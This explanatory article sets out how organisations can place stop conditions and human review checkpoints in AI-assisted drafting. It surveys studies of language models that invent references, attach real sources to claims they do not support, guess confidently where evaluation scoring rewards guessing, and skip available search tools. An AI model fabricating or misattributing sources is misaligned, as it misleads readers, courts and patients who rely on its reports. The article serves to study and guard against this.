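# Stop conditions and human review checkpoints in AI-assisted document production

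## How documents are drafted with AI and how false sources get in

Lawyers, researchers, civil servants and journalists now write many of their documents with the help of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI use. The models sometimes cite a court case or an article that does not exist, or cite a real one for something it does not contain.

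An organisation that drafts documents with AI has to set stop conditions and checkpoints in advance. A stop condition is a rule that halts the work when a certain event occurs, such as when nobody can find a cited source. A checkpoint is a point where the work waits for a person's decision. Where to put either depends on how a document gets written and where false sources enter the process.

### From request to release

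A drafting workflow is the sequence of automated and human steps that leads from a request to a released document. Suppose a city council wants a briefing on free school breakfasts. An official writes the request, which sets the question, length and readership. Software then searches databases or the web for relevant documents, a step known as retrieval. A language model drafts the text and attaches citations. The official edits the draft, often with an AI tool, and a colleague reviews it. A named person then signs off, taking responsibility for the document, and the council releases it.

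Real workflows are rarely this orderly. Some skip retrieval, so the model writes from what it learned in training. Others divide retrieval and drafting among several AI agents, each working from the previous one's output. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long cited reports, and checked a sample of each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, passages copied from a single web page were faulty 3.8% of the time. Summaries that merged all the pages from one search were faulty 62.0% of the time, and the research notes built on them 70.8%. Many of these faults were missing or incomplete citations, not false statements. Still, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports arose in the last agent, which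 assembles the text, and about 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its inputs did not fully support. The test covered only 20 research questions, and the AI judge matched human labels on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between copying from one page and merging many is too wide for these limits to explain.

Less obviously, false sources can also get in during editing. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer who took cases from Westlaw, a standard legal database, and then pasted his draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing. He said the tool altered some of the citations and added others. If that is right, checking his sources before the edit would not have helped him. A check covers only the text as it stood at the time, so the citations may no longer be correct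 after a later pass through a language model.

### Why a model can cite a paper that does not exist

Developers first train a language model to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. References follow a very regular pattern of surnames, a year, a title in the field's usual wording, a journal and page numbers. But which surnames go with which title is an arbitrary fact that a model cannot infer from patterns if it was not in the training text.

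Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this precise. They imagine using the model to sort plausible statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that its error rate when it generates text obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the model's error rate at the sorting task ("is it valid?"), |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after this first stage of training. For arbitrary facts, wrong statements vastly outnumber right ones (each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones), so the middle term is small too. A model that cannot tell true from false in some area will therefore generate falsehoods there at about twice its sorting error rate. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly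 once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages that answer because most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. Models therefore score better by guessing, as students do in an exam. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each confidently gave a plausible but wrong title.

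Experiments with references fit this account. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references. All ten had higher fabrication rates when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers are the least likely to have been in a model's training data. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web access, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that no index contained. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Only two of the 26 models declined with any frequency. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, refused about half the requests and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, though the rate was 21.3% among the requests it answered.

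### What retrieval changes

Those models worked from memory. Most professional drafting tools now retrieve documents first and give the model the text of real sources, which makes invented sources much rarer. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three models access to ten biomedical search tools and set them unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% led to no real record. The tasks differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 55.4% above, but retrieval almost certainly reduces the rate of invented sources.

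Even with retrieval, the model still writes both the sentence and the citation, so it can attach a claim to the wrong document, miscopy an identifier, or fill a gap from memory. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a database may still corrupt bibliographic data while processing search results. In Jeong's test, about 15.9% of the citations that led to a real paper did not support the claim. One model wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had held at about 91%, which was roughly correct, but gave the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Models also do not always use the search tools available to them. On a harder set of questions, two of the three models ran no searches more than 60% of the time.

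AI systems also appear to invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) followed the links cited by ten search-connected systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. A few may be real pages that the archive missed, and the ten systems are now a generation or more old. The two deep research agents together had a higher rate of such links than the simpler systems (10.7% against 4.8%), but nearly all of that came from one agent, and the other's rate was 3.5%.

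### Four things "verified" can mean

When somebody reports that the sources in a draft are verified, the word may answer any of four questions.

1. Does the source exist? A search of catalogues and databases usually settles this. A reference to a source that does not exist is a fabricated citation.
2. Do the details match? The authors, title, year, journal and identifier should all belong to the same work. Among the real papers that models named for Topaz and colleagues, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the full list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were inventions.
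3. Does the source support the claim? Somebody, or some software, has to read the source and compare it with the sentence in the draft. A reference to a real source that does not bear out the claim is an unsupported citation.
4. Is the quotation exact? The words between the quotation marks have to appear in the source in that form.

Suppose the council's briefing states that free breakfasts raise exam results, and cites a trial from 2019. The trial is real, and the authors, journal and year are correct, but it measured attendance, not exam results. The citation passes the first two questions and fails the third. A reader who follows the link will find a respectable paper on school breakfasts and may well look no further.

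Researchers have started to treat whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim as separate problems. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research tool for independent groups, credits a framework called CiteTracer with this distinction. Support is harder to settle than existence because it comes in degrees. When Jeong had a second AI judge reread the citations, the share judged unsupported fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, and human non-experts flagged even fewer in a small check.

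### How many false references reach publication

Two large audits in 2026 counted references to works that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four research archives, and tracked the share with no match. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but that share was stable until late 2022, so they treated only the increase above that level as fabricated.

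| Archive | Contents | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is a projection, because the data stop in August and the estimate assumes that the trends held to December. The method gives a rate for a whole archive but cannot show whether a particular reference is false. Most of the growth in false references came from papers in which a small fraction of the references failed to match, rather than from a few papers full of fabricated ones.

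The other audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, did identify individual references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier. A reference counted as fabricated if its identifier did not match and its title appeared in none of four databases. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* mentions a paper in which 18 of the 30 references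 were fake.

Both audits cover PubMed Central and find the steepest rise starting in mid-2024, but their rates differ widely. At about 51 references per paper, the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate comes to some 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while the *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, because the audit skipped every reference without a PubMed identifier, which probably excluded many fabricated ones, and estimated how often its flags were right but not how many fabrications it missed. The higher estimate would be too high if real but unindexed sources had also become more common since 2022. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a much smaller study with hand-checked results, also found an increase, from 3 fabricated references in the 2025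 proceedings of a leading computing education conference to 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and points out that neither proves an AI wrote each false reference. The *Lancet* paper lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. The circumstantial case for AI is still strong, because Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in the fields, and in the individual papers, whose prose showed more signs of AI writing.

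Both audits also address only the first of the four questions. Zhao and colleagues describe real sources cited for claims they do not contain as more common and harder to detect, but nobody has counted such citations on a comparable scale.

American judges have noticed the same shift. In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief she had drafted largely or wholly with AI. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem used to be fake cases, which were easier to recognise, but now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that a court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. Nearly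 all the quotations were attributed to real decisions, so checking only that the cases existed would have caught few of the errors.

### Two different safeguards

A stop condition halts the workflow when a specific problem occurs, such as a source that is missing from every database. Its author sets the rule in advance, so it applies on deadline day as it does at any other time. Because a check must be able to detect the problem, stop conditions are well suited to verifying that a source exists, that its details match and that quotations are exact. A warning that lets the workflow continue is only a flag, which people can ignore.

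A checkpoint pauses the workflow whether or not anything has gone wrong, and work continues only if a reviewer approves the draft. Whether a source supports a claim mostly has to be decided at a checkpoint, because it takes judgement. A stop condition for missing sources would not flag the council's breakfast trial, but a reviewer who opened the trial and read what it measured would catch the problem.

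However, reviewers miss false references that an automatic search can find. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the versions that journals later published, after editors and peer reviewers had seen them. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the false references. The audit had found these references largely by searching for their titles automatically. A stop condition can use the same kind of search before a document is released, though such searches also make errors.

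## Checking sources automatically, and how often the checks err

Software can look up every reference in a draft, which few reviewers have time to do. It will miss some false references and flag some sound ones, and both error rates vary greatly between tools. Before choosing a tool, someone has to identify each claim in the draft and the source meant to support it.

### The claim record

A claim record is a table with a row for each factual statement in a draft, showing its source, the supporting passage and the result of the check. A sentence often contains several statements. For example, "a 2019 trial in forty schools found that free breakfasts raised exam results" needs three rows, because the source might support the date and the number of schools but not the finding. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of partial support among nine ways a citation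 can misrepresent a real paper. The table leaves out opinions and recommendations but includes facts without a citation, since an unsourced figure is at least as likely to be wrong as a sourced one.

For the council's briefing on school breakfasts, part of the record might look like this:

| Statement | Source | Passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty schools took part in the trial | 2019 trial | Methods section, page 3 | Verified |
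| Free breakfasts raised exam results | 2019 trial | None: the trial measured attendance | Not found |
| A breakfast costs £1 per pupil | Council finance report | Page 12 gives £1.40 | Contradicted |
| Most parents support the scheme | Charity's survey | Website did not respond | Source unreachable |

The four statuses have the following meanings.

- Verified: the source exists, its details match, and a person or a program has found a passage in it that supports the statement.
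- Contradicted: the source disagrees with the draft, or the details of the reference conflict with the real record, as when an identifier belongs to another paper.
- Not found: the search ran to the end and turned up no such source, or the source exists but has no passage on the point.
- Source unreachable: the check did not finish, because a database refused the request, a website was down or the text was behind a paywall.

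Software can easily confuse the last two. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, reports that the scholarly database Semantic Scholar rejected the team's access key during testing. A checker that treats such a refusal as "no record" will report a real paper as fabricated. The tool tested in *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has this flaw. When Semantic Scholar is too busy to answer, the tool may give the reference a score of zero, which puts it in the "likely hallucinated" band.

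The opposite mistake, counting an unfinished check as a pass, also happens. Two Claude models that Kim and colleagues used as checkers returned empty answers for some biomedical references, apparently because a content filter blocked titles about viruses and antibodies. The benchmark counted empty answers as passes, so about ten false references passed unchecked with each model. Giving unfinished checks a separate status prevents both mistakes, and the stop rule can then specify what happens next.

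*Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can check reviewers' statements about papers, uses a different set of labels: supported, partially supported, contradicted and not determined. "Not determined" covers both papers that never mention the topic and cases with too little information to judge. In a drafting workflow, the author should cut the statement or find another source for it in the first case, but obtain more of the text in the second.

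### Looking up a reference

A lookup starts by parsing the reference into authors, title, year, journal and identifier. This often goes wrong when the reference comes from a PDF. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026), which introduced CiteTracer, compared several parsers. One with fixed rules got 85.6% of author fields right, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. These errors matter because a misread author list looks the same as an invented one in later steps. Neralla and colleagues add that a language model may extract slightly different fields from the same reference on different runs, which can change the verdict. A workflow that produces its own drafts can avoid most of these problems by storing each reference as separate fields from the start.

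Next, the software looks up the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that doi.org uses to redirect requests to the publisher's page. If doi.org has no record of a DOI, the code is false or mistyped. If doi.org redirects the request but the publisher's site blocks it, the result does not show whether the paper exists. When a DOI works, the software still has to compare the record behind it with the reference, since a model can attach a real DOI to an invented title. Many sound references have no DOI, and in HALLMARK only 46% of them had one.

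The software then searches several databases by title and author, because no single one is complete. Crossref holds what publishers register, DBLP covers computing and PubMed covers biomedicine. CiteTracer starts with the sources that take the fewest resources to check. It checks its store of references it has already confirmed, then any links in the reference, then eight scholarly databases at once, and searches the open web only if all of those fail. It stops as soon as the evidence shows that the reference is real. A match on the open web deserves some suspicion because search engines also pick up fabricated references, as Li and colleagues point out.

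Comparing the fields is harder than it sounds, because real references contain abbreviations, missing initials and preprints that later appeared in journals. Many tools therefore calculate a similarity score. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement on the year and v the similarity of the journal or conference names, each between 0 and 1. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and anything between as unresolved. When the researchers checked 100 results by hand, 31 of the 32 "existing" references were real and 29 of the 33 "fabricated" ones were indeed fabricated. But of the 35 unresolved references, 16 turned out to be fabricated and only 4 were definitely real.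 It would be a mistake, then, to treat "unresolved" as "probably fine".

Because a perfect title match contributes 0.60 by itself, this formula can never score a reference with a real title and entirely invented authors low enough to count as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues found that wrong authors on a real paper are a typical error for language models. Neralla and colleagues' tool also gives the title 60% of the weight. They ran it on 100 references known to be fabricated, all from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, put 28 in a middle category and passed 6 as verified. The invented titles often closely resembled real ones, and the tool detected the fabrications by their authors. Of the 47 firmly flagged references whose authors it could read, 45 scored below 30 out of 100 on author similarity. When the tool cannot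 read the authors, it substitutes the title's score, so a false reference with a borrowed title and an unreadable author list would score at least 85 and pass. The test contained no correct references, so it gives no false-positive rate.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and accepts a reference only if every field is consistent with the record, allowing for normal variation in names, venues and years. This catches invented authors but depends heavily on what counts as normal variation. "Kate" and "Katherine" may be the same person, for example, but no database will confirm it. CiteTracer puts such cases in a middle category, "potential". The category also covers blog posts and other sources missing from scholarly databases, and minor details, such as page numbers, that no public source records. Language models given the same task tend to avoid this category. Of 271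 references that belonged in it, GPT-5.5 called 174 fabricated and only 78 uncertain. CiteTracer classified all 271 correctly, but its developers also built the test.

Each of these scores needs a cut-off, and one that suits computing papers may not suit government reports. *CiteCheck* (2026) set its cut-off using 190 citations with known answers, then measured performance on 792 others. An organisation can do the same on a smaller scale with references from its own past documents.

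### Testing whether the source supports the claim

The steps so far establish that the source exists and that its details are right. The last step, comparing the source's text with the statement in the draft, is the least reliable.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that models miss a wrong page number more often than a wrong case. He took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, either substituting a different case or changing only the page number. He then gave 14 model configurations the paragraph and the text of the cited page or document, and asked whether the citation supported the point. When the case came from an unrelated document, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right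 subject, even if it didn't support the particular point.

More computation helped only partly. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40% of the citations to wrong pages in court opinions. Telling the models to check that the cited page supported the point raised detection in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also led them to reject more sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6, the model most cautious about flagging, wrongly flagged 4.1% of sound citations in court opinions but caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages. Some pages labeled wrong may have supported the point, since three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in only 84% to 88% of cases, but this disagreement is far too small to explain the misses.

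Tests outside law show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,453 citations from research papers, about two-thirds of them wrong, and gave eight models each sentence with the relevant passage from the source. The models included GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are much newer than Verma's, but the hardest errors were still those that require understanding the text, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. Extended reasoning raised scores by an average of 13.0 points for naming the type of error, but by only 1.4 points for the simpler task of judging whether the citation was correct, which is the judgment a stop condition would use. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), the highest scores among eight models were 0.908 out of 1 for judging whether a source was relevant and 0.750 for judging whether it supported the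 statement. The scores for support were too close together to separate the best model from the worst.

Wrong citations are hard to catch partly because they usually come from the right subject area. A drafting model searches for documents on the topic and then cites one of them, so the source is almost always relevant, and its relevance is little evidence that the citation is correct. A tidy citation also doesn't show that the model used the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model with retrieval, which found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

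If the drafting model has to quote the exact words it relies on, a program can use simple text matching to confirm that those words appear in the source. *ResearchQA* (2026) uses a check of this kind to reject invented evidence without relying on a model's judgment. The check ensures that the passage column of the claim record contains only text from the source. Someone still has to decide whether the passage supports the statement, and Verma's models often got this wrong even when they were given the text of the cited page.

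### The HALLMARK benchmark

HALLMARK is the most detailed comparison of reference checkers so far. It tests whether they can tell if a reference exists and its details are correct, but not if the source supports the claim citing it. Its 2,526 entries comprise 1,036 real references, nearly all to machine-learning conference papers from 2021 to 2023, and 1,490 false ones with 14 types of error. Some types are easy to catch, such as an identifier that leads nowhere or a year in the future. Harder ones include a real title paired with another paper's authors, or a title that is a word or two off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need". Kim and colleagues made most of the false entries by altering real records or having a model invent them, and took 108 from documented incidents.

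They report two rates for each checker. The detection rate is the share of false references that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags. These are some of the results on the main public set of 1,119 references:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
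| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules, several databases) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The DOI check rarely flags a correct reference but misses nearly four in five false ones, because most errors either leave the DOI intact or occur in references that have no DOI. Language models working from memory catch far more false references, but their false-positive rates differ more than tenfold between models. Giving GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference raised its detection rate but also slightly increased its false-positive rate.

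In the cascade, bibtex-updater checks every reference first and passes the ones it cannot settle to a language model with lookup tools. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed on 237. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 151 of those false, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. Undecided references count as flagged in the table, so flagging all 237 without consulting the model would have given almost the same result on this test.

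Reizinger, one of the benchmark's authors, developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror the program's own steps. The authors therefore treat the cascade's figures as an upper bound and leave the cascade out of their ranking. An audit provides some evidence that the program was not simply reproducing their labels. It found 52 real papers mislabelled as false, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them.

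Kim and colleagues built a second set with biomedical references, for which nobody had tuned the program. On its own, the program classified only 29% of the sound references. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade classified all of them and caught 97.5% of the false ones, but its false-positive rate rose to 18.9%. A government department whose drafts cite statistics, legislation and consultancy reports should probably expect a false-positive rate closer to 18.9%, or even higher, rather than the 3.7% in the table.

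Newer models have superseded all the ones in the table, so the exact figures are out of date, and current models may well do better. The figures also varied over time and with the prompt. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false-positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%, although the model name and prompt stayed the same. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, but it also cut the detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%. An organisation that relies on a model as a checker needs to test it on its own references, with its own prompt, and repeat the test from time to time.

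### Three ways the checkers fail

Kim and colleagues identify three recurring failures: checkers treat a reference's absence from one database as proof that it was fabricated, they are too quick to flag recent papers, and most of their flags are wrong when false references are rare.

The first explains why lookups did not reduce GPT-5.1's false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although a real paper is often missing from at least one. The researchers ran the same searches in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv and changed only the rule for combining the results. When one missing record was enough for a flag, the false-positive rate was 72.9%. When a paper had to be missing from all three databases, the rate fell to 4.9%, but the detection rate also fell, from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a search by title cannot catch a real title with the wrong authors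 or journal. The better rule, which bibtex-updater follows, is to flag a reference if it is missing from every database or if its details contradict the record found.

Models wrongly flag recent papers because they rely on memory. A paper published after a model's training data ends is unfamiliar to it, and most of the models treated unfamiliar papers as false. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of sound references from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024–2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged more than 59% of the newer papers. Two Claude models held steady, at 7.3% and 12.0%, but in a test on biomedical papers dated 2026, all eleven models, including those two, flagged at least 94% of the real ones. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as its reason, for instance that 2026 was in the future. Naser found that models also invent recent papers most often, so a model without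 lookups is least able to judge the references that most need checking. A database search has no training cut-off, although databases can take a while to add new papers.

Flags have low precision, meaning that only a small share of them point to a real error. The worked example below shows the arithmetic behind this.

### What counts as a hallucinated citation

The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a false reference. In four of HALLMARK's 14 error types, the cited work exists, but the reference names the wrong conference, presents a preprint as a published paper, omits some of the authors, or gives a preprint the wrong venue and year. These four types make up about a quarter of the false entries. Someone screening for invented sources might not want any of them flagged, whereas a copy-editor would want them all flagged.

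Kim and colleagues rescored every checker, counting flags on these four types as false accusations. The cascade then lost first place to bibtex-updater alone, because the cascade had flagged nearly all of these references and bibtex-updater had flagged only 60%. If the four types are left out, the cascade stays ahead. Conferences disagree about the definition too. ICML excludes most such errors, while ICLR includes egregious ones.

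The claim record gives a drafting workflow a simple way to separate two types of citation error. A work that no search can find gets the status "not found", and a real work cited with a wrong year or author gets "contradicted", with a note of which field is wrong. The organisation can then treat the two differently and compare checkers on whichever type of error it cares about.

### Five tools on 104 references

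HALLMARK gives most checkers clean references with the fields already separated. Badalova and Mayr, of the GESIS social science institute in Cologne, tested five tools under more ordinary conditions, using full PDFs where the tool accepted them. They had checked all 104 test references by hand and found 33 invented or otherwise wrong.

| Tool | False references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
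|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools caught nearly all the false references but also flagged about half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the false ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. HalluCiteChecker, which searches only three computing databases, had the fewest false alarms but missed the most false references. The references came from three documents, and 26 of the 33 false ones came from a single document, so small differences between tools mean little. But even the lowest false-positive rate, 28%, is several times that of bibtex-updater on HALLMARK. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases, limits on how often a tool may query them, and components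 that are hard to configure.

### How many flags are right

Precision depends on the checker and also on the base rate, the share of all references in the material that are false. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all references that are false and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are sound but flagged.

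Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 references, of which 2% are false. That makes 20 false references and 980 sound ones. The DOI check catches 21.8% of the 20, or about 4, and wrongly flags 4.3% of the 980, or about 42. Only 4 of its 46 flags are right. The same calculation for two other checkers from HALLMARK gives:

| Checker | False references flagged (of 20) | Sound references flagged (of 980) | Precision |
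|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Cascade | 20 | 36 | 35% |

GPT-5.1 with lookups finds 19 of the 20 false references, but it flags nearly half the list, so someone has to check 487 flags. The DOI check produces a tenth as many flags and misses 16 of the false references. The cascade does far better than either, but almost two out of three of its flags are wrong, even with the upper-bound figures. At the rates it achieved on biomedical references, it would flag about 185 sound references along with the false ones, and its precision would drop to around 10%.

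A quick way to judge a checker is to divide its detection rate by its false-positive rate. If 2% of references are false, there are 49 sound references for every false one, so the ratio has to reach 49 before half the flags are right. The ratio is about 27 for the cascade, 5 for the DOI check and 2 for GPT-5.1 with lookups. RefChecker caught 32 of 33 false references in the GESIS test, but its ratio is also about 2.

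The base rate varies widely with how people write their drafts. Kim and colleagues estimate that 2% is realistic for conference papers, but the rate they measured on real submissions was indistinguishable from zero. At the 0.7% that Jeong found for models with search tools, the cascade's precision falls to 16%. At the 55.4% that Topaz and colleagues found for models working from memory, about 71% of flags would be correct even for GPT-5.1 with lookups. A checker that is useless on a carefully sourced report may therefore be good enough for a draft that a chatbot wrote without searching.

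The balance of errors is different for support checks, because unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals, from long before chatbots, which found that 11.9% of citations seriously misrepresented their source. Jeong's test of AI-written citations found a similar share. On wrong pages in court opinions, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the errors and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the correct citations. If 120 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag 72 of them along with 115 sound ones, a precision of 38%, which is slightly better than the cascade's on fabricated references. It would also pass 48 unsupported citations as sound, so even after a draft clears an automatic support check, somebody still needs to read the sources behind its most important claims.

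## Setting the stop rule and handling a halt

Setting a stop rule takes only a little arithmetic to weigh the time people spend on each halt against the damage done by each false citation that reaches readers. Deciding what happens after a halt is harder, partly because AI agents sometimes carry on with invented material when they cannot get a source.

### The halt formula

Let p be the probability that a citation is false, L the loss if the organisation releases it, and c the cost of stopping to check. Releasing the citation unchecked loses p × L on average, while stopping costs c whether the citation turns out to be false or sound. Halting is therefore worthwhile when

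p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L

The organiser of an outdoor event can use the same rule to decide whether to hire a tent, with the chance of rain as p.

When 2% of references are false, the DOI lookup from the previous section misses 16 of the 20 false references in every thousand, so about 1.6% of the references it passes are false. About 9% of the references it flags are false. If a proper check takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, c is $10.

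- If a false citation would cost $10,000, as it might in a court filing, the threshold is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Flagged and unflagged references both exceed it, so somebody has to check every one.
- If it would cost $200, as it might in an internal briefing, the threshold is 5%. Only the flagged references exceed it.

In the $200 case, checking the 46 flagged references would cost about $460 and avoid losses of about $870. Checking the other 954 would cost $9,540 and avoid losses of about $3,100. In the $10,000 case, checking those 954 would avoid losses of about $156,000 for the same cost.

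It follows that the DOI lookup affects the decision only within a narrow range. If L is below about $107, even the flagged references are not worth checking, and above about $610 all of them are. Better checkers widen the range, as these figures show for the same 2% base rate and $10 cost:

| Checker | Flagged references are worth checking if L exceeds | Unflagged references are worth checking if L exceeds |
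|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | $107 | $610 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | $250 | $7,800 |
| Cascade | $28 | $47,000 |
| Cascade, at its biomedical rates | $105 | $16,000 |

With the cascade, then, a reviewer of the $10,000 court filing could skip the unflagged references. GPT-5.1's flags are wrong even more often than the DOI lookup's, but it misses so few false references that the unflagged ones need no further check until L reaches several thousand dollars.

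This applies only to checking that a reference exists and its details match. In the previous section's example of an automatic support check, 5.9% of the citations that passed were unsupported. That exceeds even the 5% threshold for the internal briefing, although reading a source usually takes longer than ten minutes, which would increase c and raise the threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

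An organisation rarely knows p, and estimates of it can be far off. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in recent survey papers on language models were false. When the researchers reread the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%, because the original figure came from faulty extraction. With the DOI lookup and an L of $200, every reference would be worth checking at 17% and none at 0.14%. The rate also depends on how the draft was produced. Gallant Lab's *How it works*, the manual for a neuroscience laboratory's literature-review toolkit, reports that AI search agents got about one citation in four wrong when they weren't required to verify them. At that rate, a $10 check costs less than the expected loss once L exceeds $40.

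The formula also assumes that the reviewer will find the error. If reviewers catch only a share r of false citations, a halt avoids an expected loss of only r × p × L, and the threshold rises to c/(rL). If they catch half, the threshold doubles. Under this formula, worse reviewers justify fewer halts, although it is usually more sensible to improve the review.

L is even harder to estimate. A fine or a reprint has a price, but much of the damage may fall on people who have no say in the rule, such as a patient or the other side in a lawsuit. An organisation that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. Losses also do not simply add up. The first fabricated case in a brief may do most of the harm to a lawyer's standing, with the fifth adding comparatively little.

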